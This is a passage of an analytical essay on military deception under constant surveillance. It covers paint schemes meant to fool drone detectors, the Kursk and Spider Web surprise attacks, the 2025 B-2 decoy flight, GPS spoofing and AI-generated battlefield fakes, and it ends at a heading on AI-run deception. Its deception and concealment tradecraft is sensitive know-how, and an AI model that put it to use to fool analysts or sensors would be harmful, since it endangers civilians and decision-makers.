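Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. Engineers would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain the software, and Russian crews could then change the pattern. Moore described the same problem with the tyres, where a six-month software update gains very little if the opponent puts something else on the wings the next day.

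If crews repaint every R days and Ukraine needs T days to update its software, each new pattern works for T/R of the time it is in use, up to 100%. With monthly repainting, a pattern works the whole time if the update takes six months, but only about 23% of the time if it takes a week.

Repainting a whole fleet is also slow. At 20 trucks a day, workshops would need 50 days to repaint 1,000, while Ukraine could copy one updated model to all its drones. Russian bloggers have made updating the model easier by posting photographs of the new patterns. One minute of drone video at 30 frames a second supplies another 1,800 images, though near-identical frames add little to a model's training.

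Engineers can also prepare for patterns they have not yet seen, perhaps by training the detector on simulated trucks in many random colour schemes so that it relies more on shape. Newdick mentions digital training but considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. Ukraine probably has the advantage if its units can update their software within weeks. Moore's six months was an illustration, not a measurement of Ukraine's pace. Brave1's spokesman said both sides were continuously adapting but gave no details.

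Early evidence from the battlefield consists of opinions. On 9 June, Altman published the Azov officer's view that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, even though it had stretched nets over roads and posted men with shotguns every 50 metres. The officer had an obvious interest in saying so, and the first photographs of painted trucks were less than two weeks old at the time.

Strike counts can't show whether the paint works either. NDTV reported in June that analysts had located around 150 strikes on Russian supply vehicles since early May, and ACLED, which records conflict events, later counted more than 300 strikes on logistics across the occupied south. Measuring the paint's effect would require comparing the share of striped trucks hit by drones with the share of plain trucks hit on the same roads over the same period.

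### Civilian vehicles on the same roads

The roads under attack also carry civilian traffic, so Ukraine has to be careful when it makes its detectors less strict. De Cubber told RFE/RL that software trained to find military buses must not also flag school buses.

In a hypothetical example, a drone scans 1,000 vehicles on a road, 50 of them striped military trucks. With a strict detection threshold, it finds 40% of the trucks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 950 civilian vehicles, which gives 20 correct alerts and about five false ones. Engineers then lower the threshold so that the drone finds 80% of the trucks, but it now also flags 5% of the civilian vehicles. That gives 40 correct alerts and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the alerts are wrong.

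An operator who checks each alert can reject most mistakes, but has less time for each one as alerts increase. If a unit let its drones strike without approval, nobody would catch the mistakes.

Training the detector to recognise the stripes themselves would be safer than lowering its threshold, because few civilian trucks have them. But Marijan warns that an aggressively trained system might flag a company logo on a van or a design painted on a building.

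## Surprise attacks under constant observation in Kursk and Operation Spider Web

A satellite can show an army gathering at a border, but not what its commander has decided to do. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, anyone could follow the build-up in commercial satellite images and videos of trains carrying tanks. Many observers still doubted that Russia would invade, because the troops could also have been there to frighten Kyiv into concessions. According to Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, a study for the think tank New America, American intelligence agencies learned of Russia's plans largely from sensitive sources, then released some of what they knew. Chinese companies later had the same difficulty judging intentions when they tracked the American fleet off Venezuela.

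Ukraine has since surprised Russia twice on a large scale. In August 2024, about 11,000 Ukrainian soldiers entered Russia's Kursk region, although Russian officials reportedly knew that troops were gathering nearby. In June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, Ukraine struck bombers deep inside Russia with drones hidden in trucks. The trucks looked like ordinary freight vehicles until their roofs opened.

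### How Ukraine prepared the Kursk attack

General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, spent two months preparing the Kursk attack and planned it with only a few senior officers. *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (Boyer and Becker, 2024), a US Army analysis, says the planners probably met in person so that Russia had no messages to intercept. Syrskyi did not tell Ukraine's Western allies. The Economist's sources, relayed by the Ukrainian news site Babel, said two of his earlier plans had failed because of the West, one because it had reached the Russians and the other because the allies had told Ukraine not to carry it out.

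Press reports differ on whether the soldiers learned of their mission a day or only hours before the attack. When senior officers of the 61st Mechanized Brigade heard that they were going into Russia, they thought it was a bluff to deceive the Russians. The military had announced that the brigade was moving to Vovchansk, a town in another sector.

Telling soldiers late may not prevent a leak, but it gives the enemy little time to use one. Suppose each person who knows the plan has a 1% chance of giving it away over 60 days. Ten planners would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, while 11,000 soldiers who knew for the whole period would almost certainly leak it. If the soldiers learn the plan one day ahead, the chance of a leak is still about 84%, but Russia has at most a day to notice it, believe it and move reserves.

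In an interview, *How Ukraine Took the Fight Into Russia* (Malzahn), Syrskyi said that the biggest challenge was assembling the force in secret. Newly formed brigades replaced experienced airborne units at the front, and the airborne units went to staging areas to take on more soldiers and train. They stayed far from Sumy, the Ukrainian region across the border from Kursk, until ten days before the attack, then used the forests and ravines there to hide from drones and satellites.

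Ukraine also had a cover story for the troops that Russia might see in Sumy, who were officially there to stop a Russian attack. This was plausible because Ukrainian officials had warned of such an attack since March, and Russia had kept about 23,000 troops in the area that spring before moving nearly all of them towards Kharkiv. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) adds that some units moved under the pretence of training or exchanging equipment. Ukrainian leaders also said that they could not mount an offensive before spring 2025. This matched what Russia could learn from other sources, because Western governments were advising Ukraine to stay on the defensive until then.

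Finally, Ukraine reduced what Russia could see. It chose a quiet sector because Russia had focused its drones and intelligence assets on eastern Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Ukraine’s swift push into the Kursk region shocked Russia*. Ukrainian crews also jammed Russian communications and attacked Russia's Orlan reconnaissance drones with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video link.

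### What Russia saw and why it did not act

Russia missed some of the preparations. Andrei Gurulev, a retired general in Russia's parliament, complained that the force guarding the border "didn't have its own intelligence assets". But Russian authorities reportedly knew about both the build-up in Sumy and the threat of an incursion, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Kursk Incursion* (2025).

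General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, reportedly dismissed warnings roughly two weeks before the attack. The Wilson Center's *Ukraine’s Gains in Kursk Show How Official Loyalty Overrides Truth in Russia* attributes this to a single-source Bloomberg report. Kyiv Post adds that the General Staff did not inform President Vladimir Putin, and cites Telegram channels that say Gerasimov called the warnings alarmist. According to the channels, one warning was about a plan to cut off the neighbouring Belgorod region, so even the officer who gave it may have misjudged Ukraine's aim. These details are uncertain, but they fit the institute's broader finding that Russia knew of the threat and did too little about it.

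The disbelief was understandable. Russian forces had repelled smaller cross-border raids in 2023 and March 2024. Boyer and Becker think Russian leaders also expected their nuclear threats to deter an invasion. One of The Economist's sources said the Russians probably assumed that Ukraine would need American approval for anything so bold. Acting on the warning would also have meant taking troops from Russia's offensive in eastern Ukraine.

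Bayes' rule shows why the troops' arrival was weak evidence of an invasion. Suppose a Russian analyst gives an invasion a 5% chance. Ukraine would send more troops to Sumy in 90% of cases if it planned to attack, and in 60% of cases if it feared a Russian attack. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing them raises the estimate only to about 7%. Mine-clearing vehicles would be stronger evidence, because an attacker has to cross the minefields on the Russian side. If they appear near the border before 60% of attacks but in only 10% of defensive build-ups, seeing them too raises the estimate from 7% to about 32%. That would justify sending reserves and extra reconnaissance drones.

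Once the attack began, Ukraine relied on speed. Small mechanised groups, supported by drones and jammers, advanced up to 35 kilometres into Russia in the following days. Ukrainian rockets scattered mines along their flanks, and other strikes slowed Russian reinforcements. Boyer and Becker put the captured area at 490 square miles (about 1,270 square kilometres) after 18 days, while the Institute for the Study of War's later figures imply about 1,150 square kilometres. But Russia assembled about 78,000 troops, including 11,000 North Koreans, and most Ukrainian units withdrew to the border after about eight months.

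### Drones hidden in Russian trucks

Operation Spider Web involved far fewer people than Kursk but took much longer to prepare. Vasyl Maliuk, head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), said the work took one year, six months and nine days. According to his account in Interfax-Ukraine, the president and one close colleague knew about the operation, and everyone else had a narrow role.

UNITED24 Media, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a couple named Tymofeyev set up what looked like a logistics firm in Russia. They rented a warehouse, bought trucks and hired drivers whom the SBU had screened for being reliable but not inquisitive. Russia's security service, the FSB, had questioned the couple for three hours when they returned to the country, but they went ahead anyway.

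The SBU sent the drones into Russia separately from the wooden cabins that would hide them. It also needed batteries and solar panels, which were under sanctions, and Maliuk said it had to bribe Russian customs officers. The Kyiv Independent reports that the SBU had studied how drug cartels get contraband past customs. Inside Russia, the Tymofeyevs took about a week to assemble some 150 drones and eight cabins, with the drones under the cabin roofs.

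The drivers did not know they were carrying drones. About 300 kilometres into a 3,200-kilometre journey, one of them noticed that a roof had shifted and exposed the cargo. The cover survived because the driver phoned their employer, Artem Tymofeyev, instead of the police, which gave the SBU a few minutes to invent an explanation.

On 1 June 2025 the SBU opened the roofs remotely, and 117 drones flew at aircraft on the Belaya, Olenya, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo bases. Janes identifies a fifth target, Ukrainka in the far-eastern Amur region, where the attack failed. A truck carrying part of the cargo exploded in the same region. Mediazona (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, reports that the governor described the explosion that night as a "fire" that had injured the driver.

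From above, the trucks looked like ordinary trucks carrying wooden cabins. There was no armoured column to detect, and a driver could truthfully tell the police that the load was a cabin. But the bombers stood in the open at known bases, and Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) points out that widely available satellite images make such infrastructure fairly easy to locate.

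Russia had moved some bombers to Belaya and Olenya after earlier attacks on Engels, its main bomber base. Distance protected them from drones launched in Ukraine, but not from drones launched near the bases. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour from a truck five kilometres away arrives in three minutes, so guards who saw the truck's roof open would have had only that long to work out what was happening and respond.

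### Ukraine's claims and outside counts

On the day of the attack, the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia’s rear* said that drones had "hit" 41 aircraft. A later text from the agency, *June 1, 2025*, says they "destroyed" 41. Other Ukrainian officials, cited by Stars and Stripes (2025), distinguished between aircraft hit and aircraft destroyed, as did a NATO official whose estimate appears in Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025).

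Outsiders could check these claims because the wrecks were visible in satellite images. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) compares foreign officials' statements with published analyses of the images. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* covers counts from satellite images and drone footage. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives losses of the Tu-95, a long-range bomber that can carry nuclear cruise missiles.

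| Source | Destroyed | All aircraft hit or affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian security service, first statement | No figure | 41 |
| Ukrainian security service, later text | 41 | 41 |
| Ukrainian officials in Stars and Stripes | 12 | 41 |
| NATO official in Novaya Gazeta Europe | 10 to 13 | 40 |
| Liang | 12 | No figure |
| The Insider | 15 | Up to 23 |
| Kristensen and colleagues, Tu-95s only | 7 | 8 |

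The best estimate is that about 12 aircraft were destroyed. Liang's total is seven Tu-95s, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and one transport aircraft. The later Ukrainian claim that 41 were destroyed is almost certainly wrong, since it contradicts Ukraine's own officials. The claim that 41 were hit is harder to disprove, because a small warhead can damage an aircraft without leaving marks visible in satellite images.

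Janes identified four destroyed Tu-95s and the transport aircraft at Olenya using a radar image that Umbra, an American satellite company, took two days after the attack. Kristensen and colleagues also give four Tu-95s there, but they cite Janes, so their figure is not an independent count.

The SBU also said it had hit 34% of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's main airfields. If that figure includes all 41 aircraft, the total was about 120, and the 11 bombers that Liang counts as destroyed were about 9% of it. Russia lost seven Tu-95s, about 13% of the 52 that the Federation of American Scientists had estimated, with significant uncertainty, were in service. Liang found no evidence that Ukraine destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other long-range bomber.

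### Testing the New America study

Ryan and Singer finished their study five days before Operation Spider Web. They could draw on Kursk for their conclusions, but the attack on the bombers is a new case for testing those conclusions.

Magruder's principle, the first of ten maxims of deception that originated in a CIA research project, is that it is easier to reinforce an opponent's existing belief than to change it. Kursk fits this well, because Russian leaders already thought Ukraine was too weak to attack and Ukrainian statements encouraged this belief. In Spider Web, Ukraine benefited from Russia's belief that distant bases were safer, but there is little sign that Ukraine had to reinforce it.

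Another maxim says that planners should make an opponent more certain of a particular falsehood rather than less certain of the truth. Kursk supports this less clearly. The story about defending Sumy gave Russia a specific falsehood to believe, but the Institute for the Study of War credits the surprise to ambiguity about Ukraine's intentions and capabilities. Ukraine only needed Russia to leave the border weakly defended, and a confused general staff could do that as easily as one that believed the Sumy story. A deception that requires the enemy to move troops to the wrong place probably needs a more convincing story.

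The study also recommends telling as few people as possible. Both operations did this, but Ukraine's failed offensive in the summer of 2023 shows the limits of the advice. Ukrainian planners restricted information then too, but leaked documents from partner countries described the assault force, and Russia penetrated Ukrainian communications. According to a report that Ryan and Singer quote, Ukrainian units often understood the wider plan less well than Russian commanders did. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Ukrainska Pravda's *Operation in Kursk Oblast surprised not only Russians but also Ukrainian soldiers* (2024), reported that Ukraine had also advertised that offensive with videos. Before Kursk, Syrskyi decided not to tell the allies, so partner countries had no advance plans to leak.

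Ryan and Singer are right that "battlefield transparency" is an exaggeration, but one of their arguments for this is weak. They write that surprise "by definition would be impossible" on a transparent battlefield. But Russia could have seen every Ukrainian vehicle in Sumy and still mistaken an invasion force for a defensive one. A surprised army has misunderstood something, but its sensors may have missed nothing. Small Wars Journal's article explains Kursk better because it separates visibility from understanding.

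### What better fusion could have found

Russia could probably have used software to learn more about the force in Sumy. Detecting that fresh units had arrived in the previous ten days would have required frequent satellite or drone images of roads and forest edges, and phone and radio data. Judging intent would also have required identifying mine-clearing vehicles and jammers, and data on how often Ukraine moved them up for other reasons. Dense summer foliage would have hidden some of this equipment.

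Better data might still not have changed the decision. If the reports about Gerasimov are true, human analysts had already given warning. The same commander would have received a computer's estimate of a 32% chance of invasion, and he could reasonably have asked how many earlier alerts had been false alarms. Fusion would have helped more if Russia had agreed beforehand on a low-effort response to a moderate risk, such as sending reconnaissance drones to check the border.

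Exposing Spider Web would have required mostly civilian records. The traces included a new logistics firm, truck purchases, sanctioned imports, an FSB interview and phone calls to drivers. Each was too common to be suspicious on its own. Companies and government agencies hold most of these records, so an analyst limited to public data would have had little chance of finding the plot.

The trucks' destinations were more revealing. Suppose an ordinary truck has a 1% chance of being near a bomber base on a given day. If the chances are independent, four trucks from one firm would all be near bases on the same day once in 100 million days. Across 100,000 firms with four trucks each, this would happen by chance about once every 1,000 days. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because some companies regularly supply the air force, but Russia could keep a list of those firms to screen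 them out.

This test would need live truck locations linked to their owners, and somebody would have to think of running it before the attack. The pattern also appears only when the trucks reach their destinations. An alert might then leave enough time to close the roads or search the trucks, but not if it had to pass through several offices first.

### Changes at Russian air bases

Russia responded by moving its bombers again. Kristensen and colleagues report that satellite images since the attack show most Tu-95s at Ukrainka, with only one or two each at Engels, Belaya and Olenya. The Tu-160s no longer use Belaya and have scattered among several bases, including Ugolny near the Bering Sea. Gathering the Tu-95s at Ukrainka puts them very far from Ukraine but makes that base a more valuable target for another truck attack.

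Some Russian military aircraft have moved to civilian airports. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia hides military aircraft at civilian airports* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian outlet NV found military aircraft at five such airfields in satellite images. The images showed at least four Tu-160s, one Tu-95 and one Tu-22 at Zhukovsky, near Moscow. NV accuses Russia of using passengers as a human shield. Zhukovsky has long been a flight-test centre as well as an airport, so the bombers' presence there isn't clear evidence of a new policy.

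Russia has also built shelters at its airbases. *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases* (The Moscow Times, 2025) describes July 2025 images of Khalino, in the Kursk region, that show 10 earth-covered bunkers, 12 uncovered concrete ones and eight hangar-like structures. The Barents Observer reports that Russia began building hangars for naval fighters at Severomorsk-3, in the Arctic, the same month.

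Bombers are much larger, and until recently Russia protected them mainly with blast walls, decoys and tyres on their wings. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), New START, an arms control treaty with the United States, allowed Russia to keep bombers in hangars that did not interfere with monitoring, and Russian commanders had discussed shelters since 2022.

TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers* identified at least 17 bomber-sized shelters under construction at Engels in an image from 20 June 2026. Work reportedly began in April 2025, before Spider Web, so the operation cannot have been the original reason for building them, though it may have added urgency. The shelters might not survive a large cruise missile, but they could stop small drones and hide whether a bomber is inside. If Engels holds four bombers, each in its own shelter, and an attacker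 cannot tell which of the 17 shelters are occupied, any shelter it targets has about a 24% chance of containing a bomber.

In July and August 2026, soon after that image, Ukrainian long-range drones put two more Tu-95s at Engels out of action, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames*.

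## False evidence planted in open sources

At Kursk, Ukraine relied on Russia misreading real troops. A military can also plant false or misleading evidence where it expects an opponent's analysts to find it. The United States did this in June 2025, when some B-2 bombers flew west over the Pacific in view of amateur flight trackers while seven others flew east to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. The decoys fooled reporters and hobbyists around the world, but it is not known whether they fooled Iran.

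Armed forces can also broadcast false positions, doctor satellite images and stage battlefield videos. AI makes some of these fakes easier to produce, and software that combines public data can count copies of one falsehood as several independent reports. The fakes may also mislead journalists, airline pilots and the military's own analysts, who use the same public sources.

### The bombers that flew west

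The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025) reports that planners used the decoy flight partly because they feared President Trump's social media posts were giving Iran too much warning. One military official called him the "biggest threat to opsec". The planners had a second group of B-2s leave Missouri at about the same time as the strike force, on a route that flight trackers could follow.

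The War Zone's *B-2 Bombers Head West Across Pacific Amidst Iran Crisis* (2025), written during the flight, shows how well the decoys worked. Two groups, call signs Mytee 11 and Mytee 21, left Whiteman Air Force Base overnight on 21 June, each supported by four tankers. Hobbyists followed the tankers on tracking websites and listened to the crews' radio calls to air traffic control. A public notice issued the day before had pointed to refuelling near Hawaii. Hunterbrook, an American newsroom, boasted of a "critical scoop" that began with eight tankers leaving Oklahoma, the same number that supported the decoys.

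At 1:25 pm Eastern time, The War Zone added that Reuters, NBC News and The Wall Street Journal were reporting that the bombers were going to Guam. The outlets cited unnamed American officials, some of whom said there was no order to strike Iran. But Trump had given the order the previous afternoon, and the first bombs fell about five hours after these reports. The officials may have believed what they said. In a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), General Dan Caine said that only "an extremely small number of planners and key leaders" knew about the decoy.

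The strike force flew with its transponders off and used its radios as little as possible. The Aviationist (2025) reports that it refuelled over the Atlantic, beyond the range of the ground receivers that feed tracking websites. But according to The Independent's *How Trump unleashed devastating ‘Midnight Hammer’ stealth strike on Iran*, a Missouri resident named David Shayani replied to an X post about the tankers, saying that nine B-2s had passed over his home heading "due East". He was right about the direction and posted many hours before the attack, but his was a single unverified post competing with tanker tracks, radio calls and three major news organisations.

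Accounts differ on how many bombers took part in the decoy flight. The Aviationist counts two groups of four and says six aircraft reached Guam. But the governor's office there said no B-2s had deployed to the island for the operation, according to Isla Public Media (2025). The War Zone's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii* (2025) suggests the decoy flight may have had only two bombers, with enough tankers to imply a larger force. The smaller number seems more plausible, because eight decoys and the nine aircraft Shayani saw would have been 17 of the Air Force's 19 B-2s, which need a great deal of maintenance. On a tracking website, a flight with eight tankers could look much the same whether it had two bombers or eight.

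### Whether Iran believed it

Caine said the decoy's purpose was "tactical surprise". He said afterwards that Iran's fighters had not flown and its air defences appeared not to have seen the bombers. This is weak evidence that the decoy worked, because the B-2 is designed to evade radar and PBS News reports that nine days of Israeli attacks had already debilitated Iran's air defences and military leadership. Iran might have failed to respond even if it had known the right route.

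Iran also seems to have expected an attack. Mehdi Mohammadi, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament, said the country had been expecting one on its underground enrichment site at Fordow for several nights and had evacuated the site long before (Report.az's *Advisor to Parliament Speaker* (2025)). He had reason to play down the damage, but satellite images had shown trucks and heavy machinery at Fordow's tunnel entrance on 19 and 20 June.

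The decoy could at most have misled Iran about the hour and direction of the attack, since bombers moving to Guam still looked like preparation for an attack. The New York Times says only that the decoy "presumably" misled Iran.

A White House statement may have mattered more. On 19 June, Trump's press secretary said the president would decide whether to strike "within the next two weeks", citing a substantial chance of negotiations. The New York Times calls the statement almost entirely a deception. According to Newser, an adviser told Axios that Trump "knew the media couldn't resist amplifying it".

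### False positions and identities

The decoy B-2s were real aircraft, and trackers located them correctly. A year later, the United States gave an aircraft a false identity. On 8 July 2026, Trump secretly left Turkey on a C-32A because of an Iranian threat, according to The Washington Post's *Contradicting public statements, Trump took secret flight from Turkey amid Iranian threat* (2026). Cameras filmed him boarding a Boeing 747, a larger jet, but he then left it on the far side in a catering truck. The 747 adopted the call sign "Air Force One" in midflight, although that call sign is for whichever Air Force plane is carrying the president. The C-32A flew as "Reach 18", which sounded like an ordinary transport flight, and left no public track.

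Plane spotters still recorded much of the evidence. One account reported the C-32A's arrival in Britain and its call sign that night, and two YouTube channels filmed it landing a few minutes before the 747. Nobody publicly explained what these clues meant until about a month later.

An attacker can also falsify the position a ship or aircraft broadcasts. The coordinates usually come from satellite navigation, and GPS spoofing, which means transmitting a stronger false navigation signal, will make a working transponder broadcast the wrong location. An attacker can also invent a broadcast for a vessel that is elsewhere. In June 2021, AIS ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port at Odesa.

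Spoofing can endanger people who have nothing to do with the conflict. In *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy*, a paper for an Indian think tank, Ray Goswami (2026) notes that spoofing affected numerous flights at Delhi's main airport in late 2025. Goswami also discusses the merchant ship Mercer Street, which an Iranian drone allegedly attacked in 2021 using public transponder data. If someone had falsified that data, the drone might have hit a different ship.

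Ground receivers can check the position an aircraft broadcasts by comparing when each of them picks up the signal. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. If the aircraft is 30 kilometres closer to one receiver than to another, its signal should reach the second about 100 microseconds later. A different gap means the transmitter is not at the reported position.

### Doctored satellite images

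A forger can take an old satellite image of a base and have an image generator add craters and burnt buildings. The runways and roads will match the real base, so the picture will pass a check of its location. An analyst can still detect the forgery if cars are parked exactly where they were in the old image, or if the shadows don't match the claimed time.

After the June 2025 strikes, people passed off AI-generated footage as the aftermath at an Iranian nuclear site and video game footage as B-2 activity at Guam, according to EBU Spotlight's *U.S. strikes on Iranian nuclear sites*. Forgery was a bigger worry in the 2026 war because journalists had to rely on Iranian media for many pictures of damaged American bases. But Iran had little need for fakes because it had real damage to show. The Washington Post's survey set aside 19 pictures. If all of them were forged, which nobody has shown,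 forgeries would make up 15% of the set.

The American hold on commercial images made forgeries harder to expose, because it left fewer genuine pictures to compare them with.

Ray Goswami warns that an attacker could plant AI-generated satellite images that reach a soldier's augmented-reality headset and influence which targets the soldier attacks. An army that buys images directly from a satellite operator should be harder to fool this way than one that collects them from social media, because the forger would have to tamper with the operator's system or the delivery.

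### Flag videos and the DELTA claim

Russian units have used AI videos to make it look as if they hold towns they have not captured. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, reported for the Institute for the Study of War that Russian sources increasingly rely on such videos. The institute has identified 35 that were probably AI-generated or altered, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. In one, a soldier waves a flag from a window in Dobropillia, a town in eastern Ukraine. Ruslan Leviev, an open-source investigator, noticed that the flag is suddenly attached to its pole by a different edge. Another doctored clip, posted on 15 November, supposedly shows an artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka (Katola,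 2026, *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*).

Misleading footage doesn't require AI. In June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russia was sending small groups towards the boundary of Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region to take a photo or video there, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Such a video can be genuine and filmed at the stated location, yet give the false impression that Russia controls the area.

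Russian commanders may be among those misled. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War thinks individual units make the AI videos on their own initiative, though the defence ministry has reposted several. A source told the Financial Times that officers pass false claims of captured towns up to the General Staff, which then plans attacks from places with no Russian troops. Zelenskyy said in September 2025 that captured maps showed Russian units giving their command distorted information (Katsimon (2025), in *Zelenskyy*). He has an interest in saying so, but the Financial Times source described the same problem.

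Later that month, Zelenskyy also discussed DELTA, the system Ukraine's armed forces use to map the battlefield. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he said that it records where Russian troops have entered, but not whether they are a small reconnaissance group or whether Ukrainian forces later destroy them. Someone looking at the map could therefore think that Russia occupies a village when it does not.

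Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reported that Russia "manipulates information from DELTA". Zelenskyy's quoted remarks describe correct entries that people misread. They don't support the idea that Russia broke into the system or put false data in it. Recording the size of each group and when someone last saw it would help prevent such misreadings.

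In November 2025, AI-generated videos showed invented Ukrainian soldiers describing a "critical situation" in the city of Kupiansk, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukraine's partners were also hearing Russia's claims from other sources. Zelenskyy said they had asked Kyiv to confirm that Russia had surrounded the city, which surprised him given how good their satellites are (112.ua).

### How a falsehood passes through fusion

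A fusion system that counts copies of a report as independent evidence will overestimate the probability that the report is true, as in the earlier example of the missile unit in the woods. Language models make copies harder to detect because they can word the same claim differently for each of fifty accounts, so software that looks for repeated text may miss the connection.

The B-2 case was harder still, because much of the evidence was real. Suppose an analyst thought it equally likely that the main bomber force was heading west or east. The analyst then saw four cues: the tanker tracks, the radio calls, the notice about refuelling and the officials' remarks. If each was three times as likely with the main force heading west, and the cues were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be:

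3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the main force is flying west, then sees four cues that are each three times as likely if it is as if it isn't. Treating the cues as independent would make the analyst about 99% sure. But if one American plan produced all four, they might together be worth no more than a single cue, which would make the analyst only 75% sure. Using different kinds of sensor doesn't solve this problem if the opponent controls what they all detect.

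A system can also learn to trust a source before it lies. One simple way to estimate a source's reliability from its record is:

reliability = (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

An account with 50 correct reports has a reliability score of 51/52, or about 98%. Suppose its 51st report places a missile unit at a site where the analyst had put the chance at 1%. If the account is equally reliable about occupied and empty sites, the likelihood ratio is 51, and the estimate rises to about 34%. If the report proves false, the account's reliability score falls only to 51/53, or about 96%. A second lie of the same kind would still raise a 1% estimate to about 20%.

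An opponent could easily build a record of accuracy by posting true facts that are already public. A better system would give a source little credit for such facts and more for reports that were hard to obtain. It would also trust a source much less after a lie that helped the opponent.

Large volumes of false material can overwhelm the people who check it. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, describes a Russian campaign called Operation Overload, in which journalists received emails asking them to investigate fabricated stories. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 fakes would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Ray Goswami says automated systems also take longer when they have to compare false data with trusted records, and a soldier under fire may not be able to wait.

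### Checking planted evidence

Different deceptions require different checks, because the false part is not always the image or the signal:

| Deception | What is real | What is false | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-2 decoy flight | The aircraft and their route | The impression that this is the main force | Look for activity on other routes |
| Air Force One call sign | The aircraft and its route | The president's presence | Compare the other aircraft that left the airport |
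| GPS spoofing | The ship or aircraft | Its position | Radar, or the timing of its signals |
| Doctored satellite image | Often the base | The damage | A later image from another supplier |
| Video of a raiding party's flag | The soldiers and the place | Control of the town | Evidence that troops are still there days later |

Tracing a claim to its first appearance is often the easiest check. EBU fact-checkers used street-level photographs and satellite images to show that a video supposedly filmed in Tel Aviv came from Coventry, England. Investigators often use metadata such as dates and coordinates to trace material, but Ray Goswami warns that it has become easier to forge. Analysts should therefore also ask who could have known the claimed fact when the post appeared.

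Software can group reports that share an origin and count each group once. It should group them by who controls the evidence as well as by who published it. Shayani's post deserved more weight than it seemed to at the time, because he reported something the planners had tried to hide. An analyst could have looked for other witnesses along the eastward route.

A person should review conclusions that could lead to an attack, although the reviewer may still be deceived. Experienced reporters and hobbyists spread the B-2 deception without automated fusion. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* advises decision-makers to ask how confident analysts are and whether any evidence points the other way, and warns that the first answers are almost never right. This is sound advice, but Ray Goswami points out that leaders tend to anchor on the first report they get, which in a fast-moving crisis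 usually comes from open sources.

### The case for a policy, and its costs

Ray Goswami wants India's strategy to include counter-OSINT, defined as manipulating open-source intelligence to undermine an opponent's decisions. India would also need to defend itself against the same methods. Goswami proposes a small, initially secret unit to protect Indian assessments from false data, and a network of private companies to collect data and conduct information campaigns. Goswami opposes a separate public agency, partly because domestic politics could discredit such an agency.

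The argument for planting false evidence is that opponents will study public data anyway, so a military may as well influence what they conclude. In 2022, Ukraine drew attention to an offensive around Kherson, in the south, and surprised Russia near Kharkiv, in the north-east. Tyler Rogoway, The War Zone's editor, argues that the open-source community can cause military planners trouble but also be very useful to them "when it really matters". A decoy flight costs far less than losing a bomber and may save the bomber's crew.

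But these deceptions also burden people who have not agreed to take part. Journalists on the 747 that left Turkey didn't know they were on a decoy, or how serious the threat to it was. Trump later told them they were "probably on a dangerous flight". In the first hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, officials said only that President George W. Bush was at an undisclosed location. That protected him without giving reporters a false story to publish. In Guam, the B-2 decoy and the lack of consultation renewed residents' worries about the island's strategic role.

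Fakes also make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. The researcher Sam Gregory, quoted by Taran, calls this the "liar's dividend". Someone accused of bombing a school can call a real video a fake and leave investigators to prove otherwise. A government known to plant false evidence will find it harder to convince others when it publishes the truth.

Deception can also undermine messages meant to limit a war. Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025) reports that during the June 2025 strike, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff told Iran's foreign minister that the attack was a one-off, limited to the nuclear programme. Both sides had good reason to want that message believed, but the White House had used the prospect of negotiations as cover only two days earlier, which gave Iran less reason to trust it.

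A deception may also mislead a military's own people. Caine said American forces in the Middle East had no advance warning of the 2025 strike, although commanders had already increased their protection. One day after the United States resumed strikes on Iran, many senior American officials didn't know for hours where the president was during the flight from Turkey. Analysts who don't know about a deception can pass false information to allies as fact, and Ray Goswami warns that sharing intelligence based on false data can damage trust between partners.

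Some methods do much less harm than others, so a policy could permit some and rule out others. Sending real bombers on a misleading route leaves air traffic data accurate, while false navigation signals can endanger every aircraft that receives them. A sensible policy would ban interference with civilian safety systems and keep messages about the limits of an attack truthful. It would also require a secret register of planted evidence, so that a few cleared analysts could stop their own side from acting on it. The register would need strong protection, because an opponent who obtained it would learn which evidence to ignore.

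## The RAND proposal to run deception with AI

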